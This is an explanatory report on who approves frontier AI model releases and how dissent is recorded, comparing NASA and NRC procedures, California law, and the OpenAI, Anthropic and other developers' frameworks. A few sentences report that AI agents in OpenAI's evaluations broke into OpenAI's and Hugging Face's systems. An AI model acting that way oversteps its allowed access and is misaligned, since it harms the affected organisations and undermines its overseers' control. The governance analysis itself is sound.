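# Who approves the release of frontier AI models, and how disagreement is recorded

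## What sign-off, dissent and escalation mean in a model release

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of what developers can currently build, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Before a company makes a new one available to outsiders, someone at the company approves the release. Others there may think the approval is a mistake, and they may or may not put that in writing. Some of the terms used to describe this process come from AI companies' own policies. The rest come from older fields, such as spaceflight and nuclear regulation, where organisations have long had to decide whether to go ahead when some of their own experts object.

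Lawmakers need a more precise definition than "near the limit". *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one whose training, including any later fine-tuning, used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Few companies can afford training on that scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of building a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

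### From finished training to public release

Training has two main stages. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months, developers feed the model huge amounts of text, images and other data. In post-training they refine it, usually alternating between more training and tests until they are satisfied with the results. Then they add other components, such as a filter that blocks harmful requests.

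Often the first people to use a model are the company's own staff, and their wide use of it is called internal deployment. They have the model write code, run experiments, generate training data and evaluate other models, and they can start before it is finished. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's statement that its Mythos model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". Meanwhile, testers, some of them from outside the company, look for dangerous abilities and try to break the safeguards.

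The release decision comes next. This is the decision to make the model available outside the company, usually through an app or a programming interface. The company can later shut off that access. Some developers instead publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, which nobody can recall once people have downloaded them.

Release decisions are open to dispute because performance on tests before deployment does not reliably predict risk in the real world, a problem that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evaluation gap". Two competent people can therefore look at the same results and disagree about whether to release the model, and studying those results more closely won't settle the disagreement.

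California requires developers to publish a report by a model's release date, and large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The report does not have to include who approved the release or whether anyone objected. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that the European Commission's guidance goes further and requires companies to give their reasons for proceeding.

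Outsiders see much less of internal deployment. Large developers must send California a summary of the risks from internal use, every three months by default, but the state keeps it confidential. Public criticism often pushes companies to fix a released product, but *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds no equivalent pressure on models that only staff can see.

Most public evidence therefore concerns the final decision to release a model. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues point out in *Who Can Say No?* (2026) that a release may come after hundreds of earlier decisions, such as which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. Harm can also occur before anyone has to sign off a release. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security evaluations broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing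 models.

### Approving, advising and objecting

Sign-off is approval of a release by a named person or body with the authority to refuse it. NASA's governance directive (NASA, 2023) requires several sign-offs before a project accepts a risk to human safety. Specialists in engineering, safety and health whom the project does not fund must formally concur. The people who would bear the risk, or someone who speaks for them, must agree to it, and the responsible manager must accept it.

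The decision-maker may accept or reject an advisory recommendation, so even a unanimous advisory group can lack the power to stop a release, whereas one person with sign-off can stop it alone. Microsoft's safety framework, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes, includes both roles. Executive officers receive a recommendation for deployment with the case for it, and they or their delegates "will make the final decision".

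An override is a decision that goes against an advisory recommendation, or a board's reversal of an executive's decision. An override can either allow or prevent a release. For example, a chief executive may override cautious advisers to release a model, or a board may override the chief executive to withhold it.

Recorded dissent is a written statement, kept by the organisation, that a participant disagreed with a decision and why. NASA staff who assess a decision can agree, disagree but fully support it, or disagree and raise a Formal Dissent. Someone who raises a Formal Dissent must ask for it to go on record, and the two sides then write down together which facts they agree on and where they differ. Staff who disagree but support the decision leave no such record, so the absence of a Formal Dissent is weak evidence that everyone agreed.

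Escalation means taking an objection to a person or body above, or outside, those who made the decision. At NASA, a dissenter who is unhappy with the answer can appeal one level at a time, up to the Administrator, who runs the agency. A manager who rejects the dissent while an appeal is pending has to give reasons to both the dissenter and the managers above.

### Disagreement, breach and whistleblowing

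Disagreement with a judgement, noncompliance reports and whistleblowing call for different procedures, but people often confuse them. Someone who disagrees with a judgement accepts that the policy allowed the decision but thinks it was the wrong one. Someone who files a noncompliance report claims that the company broke its own policy, for instance by skipping a test that its framework requires. Whistleblowing is defined by where the person takes the claim, which is to an authority or to the public.

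Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules (NRC, 2023), staff can use a "differing professional opinion" programme to disagree with the agency's established technical, legal and policy positions. Allegations of fraud or misconduct go to the inspector general instead. Employees keep their separate right to take safety concerns to the inspector general or to Congress, whether or not they use the programme.

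In California, the distinction affects which AI company staff get legal protection. State law protects employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents when they report what they have reasonable cause to believe is either a violation of the frontier AI law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Violations include a large developer's failure to follow its own published framework. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than a billion dollars of damage. The protection covers reports to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not to journalists. These provisions don't protect a tester who merely thinks that the chief executive weighed the evidence badly, unless the danger is that large.

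In practice, disagreement is hard to distinguish from breach. If a framework requires "adequate" safeguards, a tester who finds them inadequate can describe the same complaint as a disagreement or as a breach of the framework.

### An invented case

Suppose a company called Larkfield plans to release a new model, Larkfield 3, on Monday. A tester has spent two weeks attacking the filter that should block requests for help with making dangerous pathogens. She got past it in 11 of 200 attempts and thinks it is too weak. A five-member advisory group reads her results. Three members recommend release with extra monitoring of users' accounts, and two want a four-week delay to retrain the filter. The CEO approves the release.

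Five questions pull the roles apart, and they work equally well on a real company.

1. Who recommends? The five-person group. The tester supplied the evidence but has no vote, so the tally of three to two leaves her out.
2. Who decides? The CEO, alone. Because the majority favoured release, the approval is not an override. If one member had switched sides, the same approval would have been.
3. Who can reverse the decision? The board, if it hears about the disagreement in time. Larkfield runs the model on its own servers, so it could also withdraw it next month. If it had published the weights, nobody could.
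4. What does the company write down? That depends on its rules, and the two versions below show how much can turn on them.
5. Where can a person who objects go? The tester can go to her manager, and to the board if Larkfield gives her a route there. She can go to the Attorney General with legal protection only if her claim meets the state's conditions.

Companies divide these roles differently. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group (SAG) that makes recommendations and a board-level Safety and Security Committee (SSC) that oversees. At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) shares approval with the CEO, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of outside trustees, receives risk assessments.

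If Larkfield keeps only the outcome, its record might read:

> 12 May. The advisory group reviewed the safeguard tests for Larkfield 3 and recommended release with account monitoring. The CEO approved release for 18 May.

If it keeps the dissent too:

> 12 May. The advisory group voted three to two to recommend releasing Larkfield 3 with account monitoring. The minority wanted a four-week delay to retrain the pathogen filter. The tester who attacked the filter objects to release because she got through in 11 of 200 attempts and expects outsiders with more time to do better. She would withdraw her objection if a retrained filter let her through at most once in 200 attempts. After reading her objection, the CEO approved release for 18 May because he expects monitoring to catch accounts that make repeated attempts. The group will check his expectation against the first 30 days of data.

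The short version is entirely true, but it omits the long version's failure rate, prediction and date for checking that prediction, so a board member who reads it has no reason to ask questions.

A written objection does not help if it never reaches the people making the decision. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that, before the 1986 launch, a contractor advised in writing against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit. The contractor's management then reversed its position, but its engineers kept objecting. The people who decided to launch did not know about the written advice or the engineers' continued opposition. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched had they known all the facts.

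### Arguments for and against recording dissent

One argument for recording dissent is that it improves the decision. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations* (2006), Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues gave 135 three-person groups a hiring problem that they could solve only by pooling what each member knew. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference hardly ever solved it. Groups that began in disagreement did significantly better, even when every member started out wrong, mainly because they discussed the problem more intensely. This is good evidence for airing disagreement before a decision, but only indirect evidence for writing it down, which helps mostly by forcing the decision-maker to read and answer the objection. The record of formal channels is also not encouraging. *Stifling Dissent*, a report by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight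 (POGO), found few public cases in which a US agency's dissent channel had led to a change of policy.

A simpler reason to record disagreement is that the company can learn from it later. A record made at the time shows what each person predicted before anyone knew the outcome. After a few releases, Larkfield could tell whether its testers are alarmist or its CEO is too relaxed. Memory would be less reliable, because people tend to remember having been right.

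To make decisions accountable, Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to record who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision beforehand, who made it, whether anyone could still undo it, and what followed. A public summary would name anyone who overrode a warning. The challengers' names would stay with an outside supervisor, so that a junior employee could object without being punished. They acknowledge that a record only makes people explain themselves, while accountability also needs consequences, and that a company can log an objection after the decision, when it could no longer have changed anything.

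The best-studied argument against recording dissent is that people speak less freely when someone is keeping a record. In 1993 Alan Greenspan, then head of the US Federal Reserve, told Congress that releasing transcripts of the Fed's interest-rate meetings would drive out candid debate. The Fed decided to release them five years after each meeting. *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) found evidence that the change altered members' incentives to voice dissent, though LSE's *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations* (2017) disputes that the deliberations suffered. The Fed evidence is about word-for-word transcripts that the public will eventually read. A short written objection that stays inside a company should discourage debate less, although nobody can promise the tester that it will stay there.

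Legal exposure is probably the objection that weighs most with companies. California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to follow its own framework, and a state lawyer would look for a memo in which a tester calls the safeguards too weak. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that a company can use a record to defend a reasonable decision that turned out badly. That is true if the decision-maker answered the recorded objection, but if they ignored it, the record is a liability. A company choosing its rules in advance may not know which its decision-makers will do.

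Delay is the remaining worry. The NRC aims to resolve a differing opinion within 135 business days (about 27 weeks) and an appeal within 77 (about 15 weeks). An AI company that waited this long would miss its release date by months. But the NRC uses that time to have a panel investigate the dispute, and its programme accepts only challenges to positions the agency has already adopted. POGO distinguishes channels that merely report dissent to leaders from channels that try to resolve it. Reporting dissent takes little time, and someone could have written Larkfield's longer record in an hour.

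### Where the evidence comes from

Outsiders trying to answer the five questions about a real company have to rely on sources that each have limits. Safety frameworks and reporting policies state intentions, but they are weak evidence of practice, because organisations sometimes set up a committee to look responsible and then carry on as before. Laws show what a company must do, but not whether it complies. Documents released with a model cover actual decisions, but the company writes them and has a strong incentive to present those decisions as sound.

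Board disputes and court cases can make public internal messages and sworn testimony that no company would release voluntarily. But this evidence appears only after something has gone wrong, so it makes failures look more common than they are and reveals little about ordinary releases. Employees' accounts are incomplete and biased, because each person saw only some of what happened and those who speak up are often the ones who lost the argument. The committees that monitor clinical trials have left a longer and more orderly record of advice and disagreement, but it concerns medical treatments, where the people deciding can usually count the patients harmed so far.

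## Approval rules at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published the procedure they follow before releasing a model that could help cause a catastrophe, mainly in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anthropic revises its policy often, and the current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. Executives make the final decision at both companies. The companies differ more in who advises those executives and who else can read the advice.

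| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who recommends? | The SAG, a group of company leaders | Staff experts draft a Risk Report and colleagues criticise it |
| Who decides? | The CEO, or someone the CEO designates | The CEO and the RSO |
| Who can reverse the decision? | The board | The policy has no rule on reversal, but the board and the LTBT must approve some Risk Reports |
| What does the company write down? | The reports sent to the SAG, and the SAG's decision and reasoning | The Risk Report and the internal feedback on it |
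| Where can a person who objects go? | A channel for concerns about breaches of the framework or how OpenAI applies it | The feedback round before approval, or a channel for noncompliance reports |

### OpenAI: from test results to the CEO

OpenAI's framework covers three kinds of ability, which are helping to make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research itself. It defines two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A High model would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage). A Critical model would create a kind of threat with no precedent. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also requires them during development.

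The procedure applies to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. It also applies to major changes in how people can use an existing model, such as publishing its weights, and to some agents that only staff will use. When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the SAG decides, and this is one of the few final decisions the group makes.

OpenAI staff first run automated tests and send the results to the company's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) in a Capabilities Report. The SAG can then decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or ask for slower, more thorough tests, such as attacks by human experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, the SAG also needs a Safeguards Report, which sets out how the release could lead to severe harm, how well the safeguards work, how much risk remains and where the information is limited.

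The SAG can then make one of three findings:

1. The safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI should release the model.
2. The group needs more tests of the safeguards before it can tell.
3. The safeguards are not good enough, and OpenAI should strengthen them or change the terms of release.

The list does not include a plain recommendation against release. If the SAG thought no available safeguard would work, it would have to request one that doesn't exist yet. OpenAI also wants the SAG to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing severe risks.

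The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) sends its recommendation to "OpenAI Leadership", which means the CEO or the CEO's delegate. Leadership decides whether to release the model and accepts whatever risk remains. OpenAI also lets leadership decide without the SAG's participation, so that the group cannot "filibuster". If the CEO decided before the SAG had reached a finding, the decision would not count as an override, because there would be no recommendation to go against.

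If the CEO released a model against the SAG's finding, OpenAI could probably defend the decision as consistent with the framework. The framework allows leadership to reject the SAG's recommendations and gives leadership "all final decisions", so OpenAI could argue that the CEO had looked at the same safeguards and judged them adequate. The argument against OpenAI is that a High model must have sufficient safeguards before release, and the SAG is responsible for assessing whether they are sufficient. But an employee who sided with the SAG would be disagreeing with a judgement, so a noncompliance report would be hard to sustain.

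### The CEO's advisers and overseers

Leadership appoints the SAG's members and chair. Members serve one-year terms, which leadership may renew, and OpenAI expects the chair to rotate. The framework has no rule on removing a member mid-term, but a CEO who found a member too cautious would have to wait at most a year to replace them. The members are also leaders inside the company, so they may depend on the CEO for those jobs as well as their seats on the SAG. The SAG can ask outside experts for an opinion but doesn't have to.

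There is no voting rule either. The chair "makes any final decisions needed for the SAG", so if the group split three to two, the chair could decide in favor of the two. The CEO, who receives the group's advice, therefore chooses the person who has the final say over it. A chair with a strong reputation might still be quite independent in practice, but the rules don't protect that independence.

OpenAI's board may reverse a decision or order a different course of action, and it is the only body in the framework that outranks the CEO. Its Safety and Security Committee has "visibility into processes", can review decisions and can require reports from leadership. However, OpenAI has no rule that the CEO must tell the committee when the Safety Advisory Group has objected, or must give the committee time to look at a decision before the release. If the board learned of an override only after OpenAI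 had published a model's weights, it would be too late to reverse the decision.

OpenAI commits to documenting the reports that go to its Safety Advisory Group (SAG), along with the group's decision and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, subject to limits on highly sensitive information. A dissenting employee could compare the recommendation with what OpenAI released to work out whether the CEO overrode the group. For major releases, OpenAI says it will publish the reasoning for its decision, with redactions where necessary, but it does not commit to publishing the SAG's recommendation.

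### A written justification for accepting risk

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 as a second set of rules alongside its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wrote it to meet its obligations under California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework, starting at about the level California defines as a catastrophic risk. It refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who approves a release, so the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and the CEO keep their roles.

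OpenAI's main addition to the record is a written justification, completed before release, of why the remaining risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning "may no longer hold". This resembles the CEO's prediction about account monitoring in the longer Larkfield record. If OpenAI released a model on similar grounds, its justification should state what would undermine those grounds.

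However, the justification only has to make the case for release. The SAG's recommendation informs it "as available and appropriate", and the writer does not have to present or answer an opposing view. A reader might not learn from this document whether the SAG had objected.

The second framework also gives a role to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides the company's models in the EU. Its directors oversee systemic risk there, but OpenAI does not specify whether they could block a European release that the CEO had approved. Material changes to this framework go to the Irish board and to the SSC "for oversight", and OpenAI publishes its reasons for them within 30 days.

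OpenAI designates this document as its framework under California law, so the state's penalties for failing to follow a published framework apply most directly to it. It is less clear whether the penalties would cover the rules on the SAG, which are in an appendix to the other document.

### The rewrite and the Preparedness team

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, so its approval rules may soon change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* links the decision to models that were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds in the framework, most of which dates from 2023. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI thinks the framework no longer fits the systems the company is building.

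In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. Earlier in August, OpenAI had concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its forthcoming model Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and still linked to the April 2025 version. OpenAI had not promised to update the framework first, but it assessed its first Critical model under rules it had already decided to replace.

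The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still seems to apply, as no newer text appears to have come out by early December. According to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, the company was still working on a framework for documenting the safety of training runs. Under the current rules, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and leadership decides on them. The CEO can therefore add or remove limits on their own authority unless the board steps in.

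OpenAI and the Financial Times also disagree about the staff who assess these risks. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July 2026, weeks after the company's models had attacked Hugging Face. A spokesperson replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." OpenAI says it has research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, who all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

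The two accounts agree that senior staff are in charge of separate risk areas, but disagree about whether this arrangement still amounts to a Preparedness team. Constantin worries that no single team now has a full view of the risks. Formally, the SAG still does, because it receives all the Capabilities and Safeguards Reports, and Jain oversees all three areas. But the group's advice can only be as good as those reports, and a restructuring could make them better or worse without any change to the approval rules.

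### Anthropic: how a Risk Report gets approved

Anthropic's procedure centres on the Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. Each report covers all the models the company has released and some that only its staff use. It describes what the models can do, how the safeguards work and how much risk remains. Anthropic must also say whether it thinks the benefits justify that risk, and why.

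Staff experts carry out the assessment and write the draft. Anthropic then asks other staff, and usually trusted outsiders, for criticism, especially of weak methods, gaps in the analysis and places that need more evidence. The draft and feedback go to the CEO and the RSO, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and decide on any model release or development plans that depend on it. After approving the report, they must promptly send it to the board and the LTBT, along with their decision and the internal feedback.

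Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) has a stronger position than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, because the RSO shares in the release decision while the group only advises. If a release needs approval from both the CEO and the RSO, which is the natural reading of Anthropic's policy, the RSO can block it alone. However, the policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them and no rule on who appoints the RSO or can dismiss them. The RSO is an employee, so if the CEO can replace them at will, the veto depends on their willingness to risk their job.

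The RSO also proposes changes to the policy, oversees how the company carries it out, receives noncompliance reports and settles questions of interpretation. If someone thinks the RSO approved a release wrongly, the same person may decide what the relevant rule means. Anthropic partly addresses this by letting staff send noncompliance reports to other recipients, including a board member when the report is about the RSO.

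The best feature of Anthropic's procedure for anyone who disagrees is probably that the board and the trustees receive internal feedback by default. OpenAI's board can demand information, but it has to know what to ask for. Anthropic's board and trustees normally get the feedback after the executives have decided, however, so it can't influence the decision unless they persuade the executives to reconsider. The policy gives them no power to reverse an approval, but both have influence that it doesn't mention. A company's board can usually direct its chief executive, and the LTBT elects members of Anthropic's board.

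### When the board and trustees must approve

The board and the LTBT must approve a Risk Report themselves when "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. Such an analysis argues that a company's own models add little to the danger other developers' models already create. Suppose rivals' models put the yearly chance of a pathogen attack at 2%, and Larkfield 3 would raise it to 2.1%. Larkfield could argue that its model adds only a tenth of a percentage point. But ten companies could each make the same argument, and together their models would add a full percentage point.

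In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept risks below acceptable levels. It replaced that approach in February 2026 with version 3.0, which separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic explained that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe.

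The change makes it much harder for people who object to a release to argue that Anthropic has broken its commitment. Under the old text, a tester could argue this if they thought the safeguards were too weak. The new text lets Anthropic acknowledge a high risk and still go ahead because it thinks the benefits are larger, even if the tester strongly disagrees. Approval by the board and the trustees partly replaces the rule that Anthropic gave up.

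If Anthropic considers the industry's total risk high and relies even partly on a marginal argument, the Risk Report must compare its models and safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected its assessment, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The extra approvals are required only if the argument plays a "major" role. The policy doesn't define "major", and the RSO makes the judgement calls on interpretation. The RSO therefore has a large part in deciding whether the extra approvals apply, despite being one of the two executives whose authority they would reduce.

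OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but only if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These limits are firmer than those Anthropic sets for a marginal risk argument. But OpenAI requires no extra approval from its board, so the CEO would decide whether the company had stayed within them.

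### Outside reviewers and their disagreements

Across both companies' rules, external reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports have the clearest duty to put disagreement in writing. When Anthropic commissions a full external review, the reviewer must say whether they disagree with any of the report's key claims and, if so, why. They must also assess whether Anthropic had good reasons for its redactions. Anthropic asks for a public written report. Reviewers must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them during the review.

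Anthropic selects the reviewers after consulting the board, and the LTBT must approve the choice. Neither a reviewing organisation nor the people doing the review may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and those people can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works there. Anthropic also wants to avoid reviewers whose whole business depends on AI companies continuing to hire them. These conditions are much stricter than those for OpenAI's SAG, whose members work for the person they advise.

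A full external review is compulsory only when two conditions are met. First, the Risk Report covers a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that signals a similarly dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Second, the public version leaves out so much that readers could not tell whether they agreed with its conclusions. In other cases, Anthropic describes external review as a practice it is working towards. Since version 3.2, in April 2026, the LTBT has also been able to request a public or private review of all or part of any Risk Report.

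The reviewer's disagreement may also come late. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the LTBT, and asks for comments within 30 days. By then the CEO and the RSO have normally approved the report, and the public comments could arrive about five weeks after the board receives it. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the LTBT see the report, and that it may require this later. For now, an external objection is more likely to affect the next decision than the current one.

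Roughly once a year, Anthropic also hires a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer does not judge whether the outcomes were right. For example, a reviewer could find that the executives failed to send the feedback to the trustees, but not that they were wrong to ignore it. An earlier self-assessment shows the kind of problem such checks can find. In October 2024, Anthropic found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities (Anthropic, 2026). The second problem matters more, because tests without these techniques can make a model look safer than it is.

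### What Anthropic requires for a single release

Risk Reports don't accompany each release, so a new model can come out months before the next report. Anthropic's policy specifies much less about what must happen then. The RSO's duties include approving "relevant" decisions to develop or deploy models on the basis of the company's risk assessments, but the policy doesn't define which decisions are relevant. The CEO and the RSO might already have approved the release as one of the plans that depended on the last Risk Report. If they hadn't, the policy doesn't make clear whether the CEO would have to approve it too.

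Anthropic must publish a separate risk analysis if a new model is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. The relevant risks are biological and chemical weapons, harmful behaviour by the model in high-stakes settings, and automated research. If Anthropic decides that the model is only a modest improvement, the policy requires no new analysis.

The approval procedure described above doesn't clearly apply to an analysis, even when one is necessary. Anthropic's rules on internal feedback, executive approval and notice to the board refer to Risk Reports. So does its rule on marginal risk, which requires the board and the LTBT to approve "the Risk Report". If Anthropic justified a release between reports by pointing to its competitors, there might be no report for them to approve. The company might well consult both bodies anyway, and it has to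 brief the LTBT regularly. OpenAI's text is clearer, because under it the SAG reviews each release that the framework covers.

Anthropic requires itself to review some internal decisions after the fact. When it lets staff use an especially risky model between reports, it must explain in the next Risk Report how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable given what it has since learned. The report must also cover any models released to the public in the meantime, but Anthropic doesn't have to revisit its decisions to release them.

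### What would happen to one person's objection

Neither company requires anyone to record an individual employee's dissent from a release decision. The Larkfield case shows how an objection could be lost or preserved under each company's rules.

At OpenAI, the tester's 11 successes in 200 attempts should appear in the Safeguards Report, which must include details of how well the safeguards work. The report doesn't have to include her opinion that the company should wait. When the advisory group splits three to two, the chair decides its position, and OpenAI must then document the group's decision and reasoning. The record could include the minority's argument for a four-week delay, but giving only the majority's reasons would meet the requirement. The tester could request a summary, but it might not include her objection or the minority's.

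If Anthropic is drafting a Risk Report, a tester who objects to a release can submit her objection as feedback. The feedback goes to the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and later to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so it could reach people whom an OpenAI tester's objection might never reach. But Anthropic doesn't specify whether they get her own words or a summary, whether her name is attached, or whether anyone has to answer her. It asks for flaws in the report, and the report might describe her test results accurately while reaching a conclusion she thinks is reckless. If the release falls between two Risk Reports, the policy doesn't guarantee her a feedback round.

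OpenAI and Anthropic leave the recording of disagreement to whoever writes up the decision or collects the feedback, whereas at NASA the person who disagrees can start a Formal Dissent and have it put on record. The difference matters most when the objector is junior or alone, because the people keeping the record have little reason to think the objection will be important later.

### Why executives have the final say

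Neither company explains in these documents why it leaves the decision with executives. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post that introduced the current version, says only that the SAG's guidance goes to leadership for final decisions. The ban on filibustering suggests that OpenAI was worried about delay. OpenAI also notes in the framework that it can release better models more often than before and wants its testing to keep up.

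Anthropic's argument about competitors explains why it wants to be free to continue when others do, but not why the CEO and the RSO should make that decision. In fact, when the competitive argument matters most, Anthropic requires the board and the trustees to agree.

There are still reasonable arguments for executive control. Someone has to weigh the risks of a release against its benefits, and an advisory group that looks only at severe risks doesn't consider the benefits. A single decision-maker is also easier to hold responsible than a committee. And safety advisers with a veto might be too cautious, since people would blame them for a disaster but would hardly notice the benefits of a model they had held back.

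Executives face pressure to bring in revenue and keep up with competitors, while most of the people a catastrophe would hurt have no say in the decision. For risks to human safety, NASA requires the agreement of independent specialists and the people at risk, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic requires this for an ordinary release. The arguments for executive control may justify letting a CEO weigh the evidence and decide, but they are much weaker as a defence of letting the CEO choose the advisers or go ahead before the advisers have finished.

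Anthropic writes that the best approach would probably be for third parties to govern all the relevant frontier developers and determine whether their safety arguments are adequate. Its own policy currently requires outside approval of a Risk Report only from the LTBT's trustees, and only when marginal risk plays a major role.

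## Approval rules at other frontier developers

Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI have also published safety frameworks, but none explains its release decisions in as much detail as OpenAI or Anthropic. Four of the five rewrote their frameworks in 2026, as deadlines approached under American and European rules. Microsoft published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which is separate from OpenAI's document of the same name, in February. Meta announced a new version of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* on 8 April in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, followed on 17 April. xAI (2026) replaced a six-month-old framework on 30 June. Amazon has apparently not updated its framework since February 2025, before California passed its frontier AI law.

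The leading Chinese developers don't seem to have published any approval rules. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, found no published safety framework at Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek or Z.ai. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, kept by METR, a non-profit that specialises in testing AI models, lists Zhipu (now Z.ai), Minimax, 01.AI and France's Mistral among the companies that promised in 2024 to publish a framework but had not done so by late 2025. Chinese companies do face binding rules on labelling AI content and reporting incidents. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) credited those rules with making Chinese firms more accountable than Western ones in some areas, but outsiders can't learn from them who approves a release.

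In the table, "not stated" means that the company does not address the point in its framework. It may still have an internal rule.

| Company | Who approves a release? | Is the approver named? | Must the decision be documented? | Does a board have a role? | Is disagreement mentioned? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | The CEO or a delegate, advised by the SAG | Yes, by office | Yes: the SAG's reasoning and a justification for accepting the risk | It can reverse a decision | Leadership may reject the SAG's advice; individual dissent not stated |
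| Anthropic | The CEO and the RSO | Yes, by office | Yes, for Risk Reports | It receives every Risk Report and must approve some | Yes: internal feedback and external reviewers' disagreements |
| Google | "the appropriate governance function" | No | Risk assessment required; record of the decision not stated | Not stated for releases | Not stated |
| Meta | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk | Yes, by office | Yes: a public report gives the "rationale for deployment decisions" | General oversight of compliance | Not stated |
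| Microsoft | "Executive Officers" for AI governance, or delegates | Partly | Written recommendation required; record of the decision not stated | General "board oversight" | Not stated |
| Amazon | "senior leadership" | Partly | Test report required; record of the decision not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| xAI | Not stated | No | Risk assessment results "will be documented"; record of the decision not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

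### Named officers and unnamed bodies

Of the five developers, Meta is the clearest about who approves a release. Its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk assign each model a risk level, based on tests run without safeguards. Staff then add safeguards and assess the remaining risk, after which the two officers can ask for more tests, require stronger safeguards or approve the release.

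Meta describes the final release decision in two ways. In one passage, the Chief AI Officer "or" the Director decides. In another, releases need "the approval of the Chief AI Officer", who supervises the Director. The difference matters if the Director wants to release a model and the Chief AI Officer doesn't. If only the Director objects, both versions seem to let the Chief AI Officer release the model anyway. The Director therefore has less power to block a release than Anthropic's RSO, who can probably do so alone.

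At Microsoft, staff who recommend a release to the executives must argue that safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium, that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that customers can use the model securely. The executives also check that staff made a good-faith attempt to find out what the model can do. They can delegate the final decision, and Microsoft sets no minimum seniority for the delegate. Microsoft describes no way to release a model that staff have declined to recommend, whereas OpenAI explicitly lets its CEO reject the advice of its Safety Advisory Group (SAG).

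If one of Amazon's models exceeds a danger threshold, the testers report to the senior vice-president whose team built the model, the Chief Security Officer and legal counsel. "Senior leadership" then approves the safeguards and makes a "go/no-go decision". Amazon doesn't specify whether "senior leadership" means those three people, or whether the Chief Security Officer could stop a release that the senior vice-president wanted.

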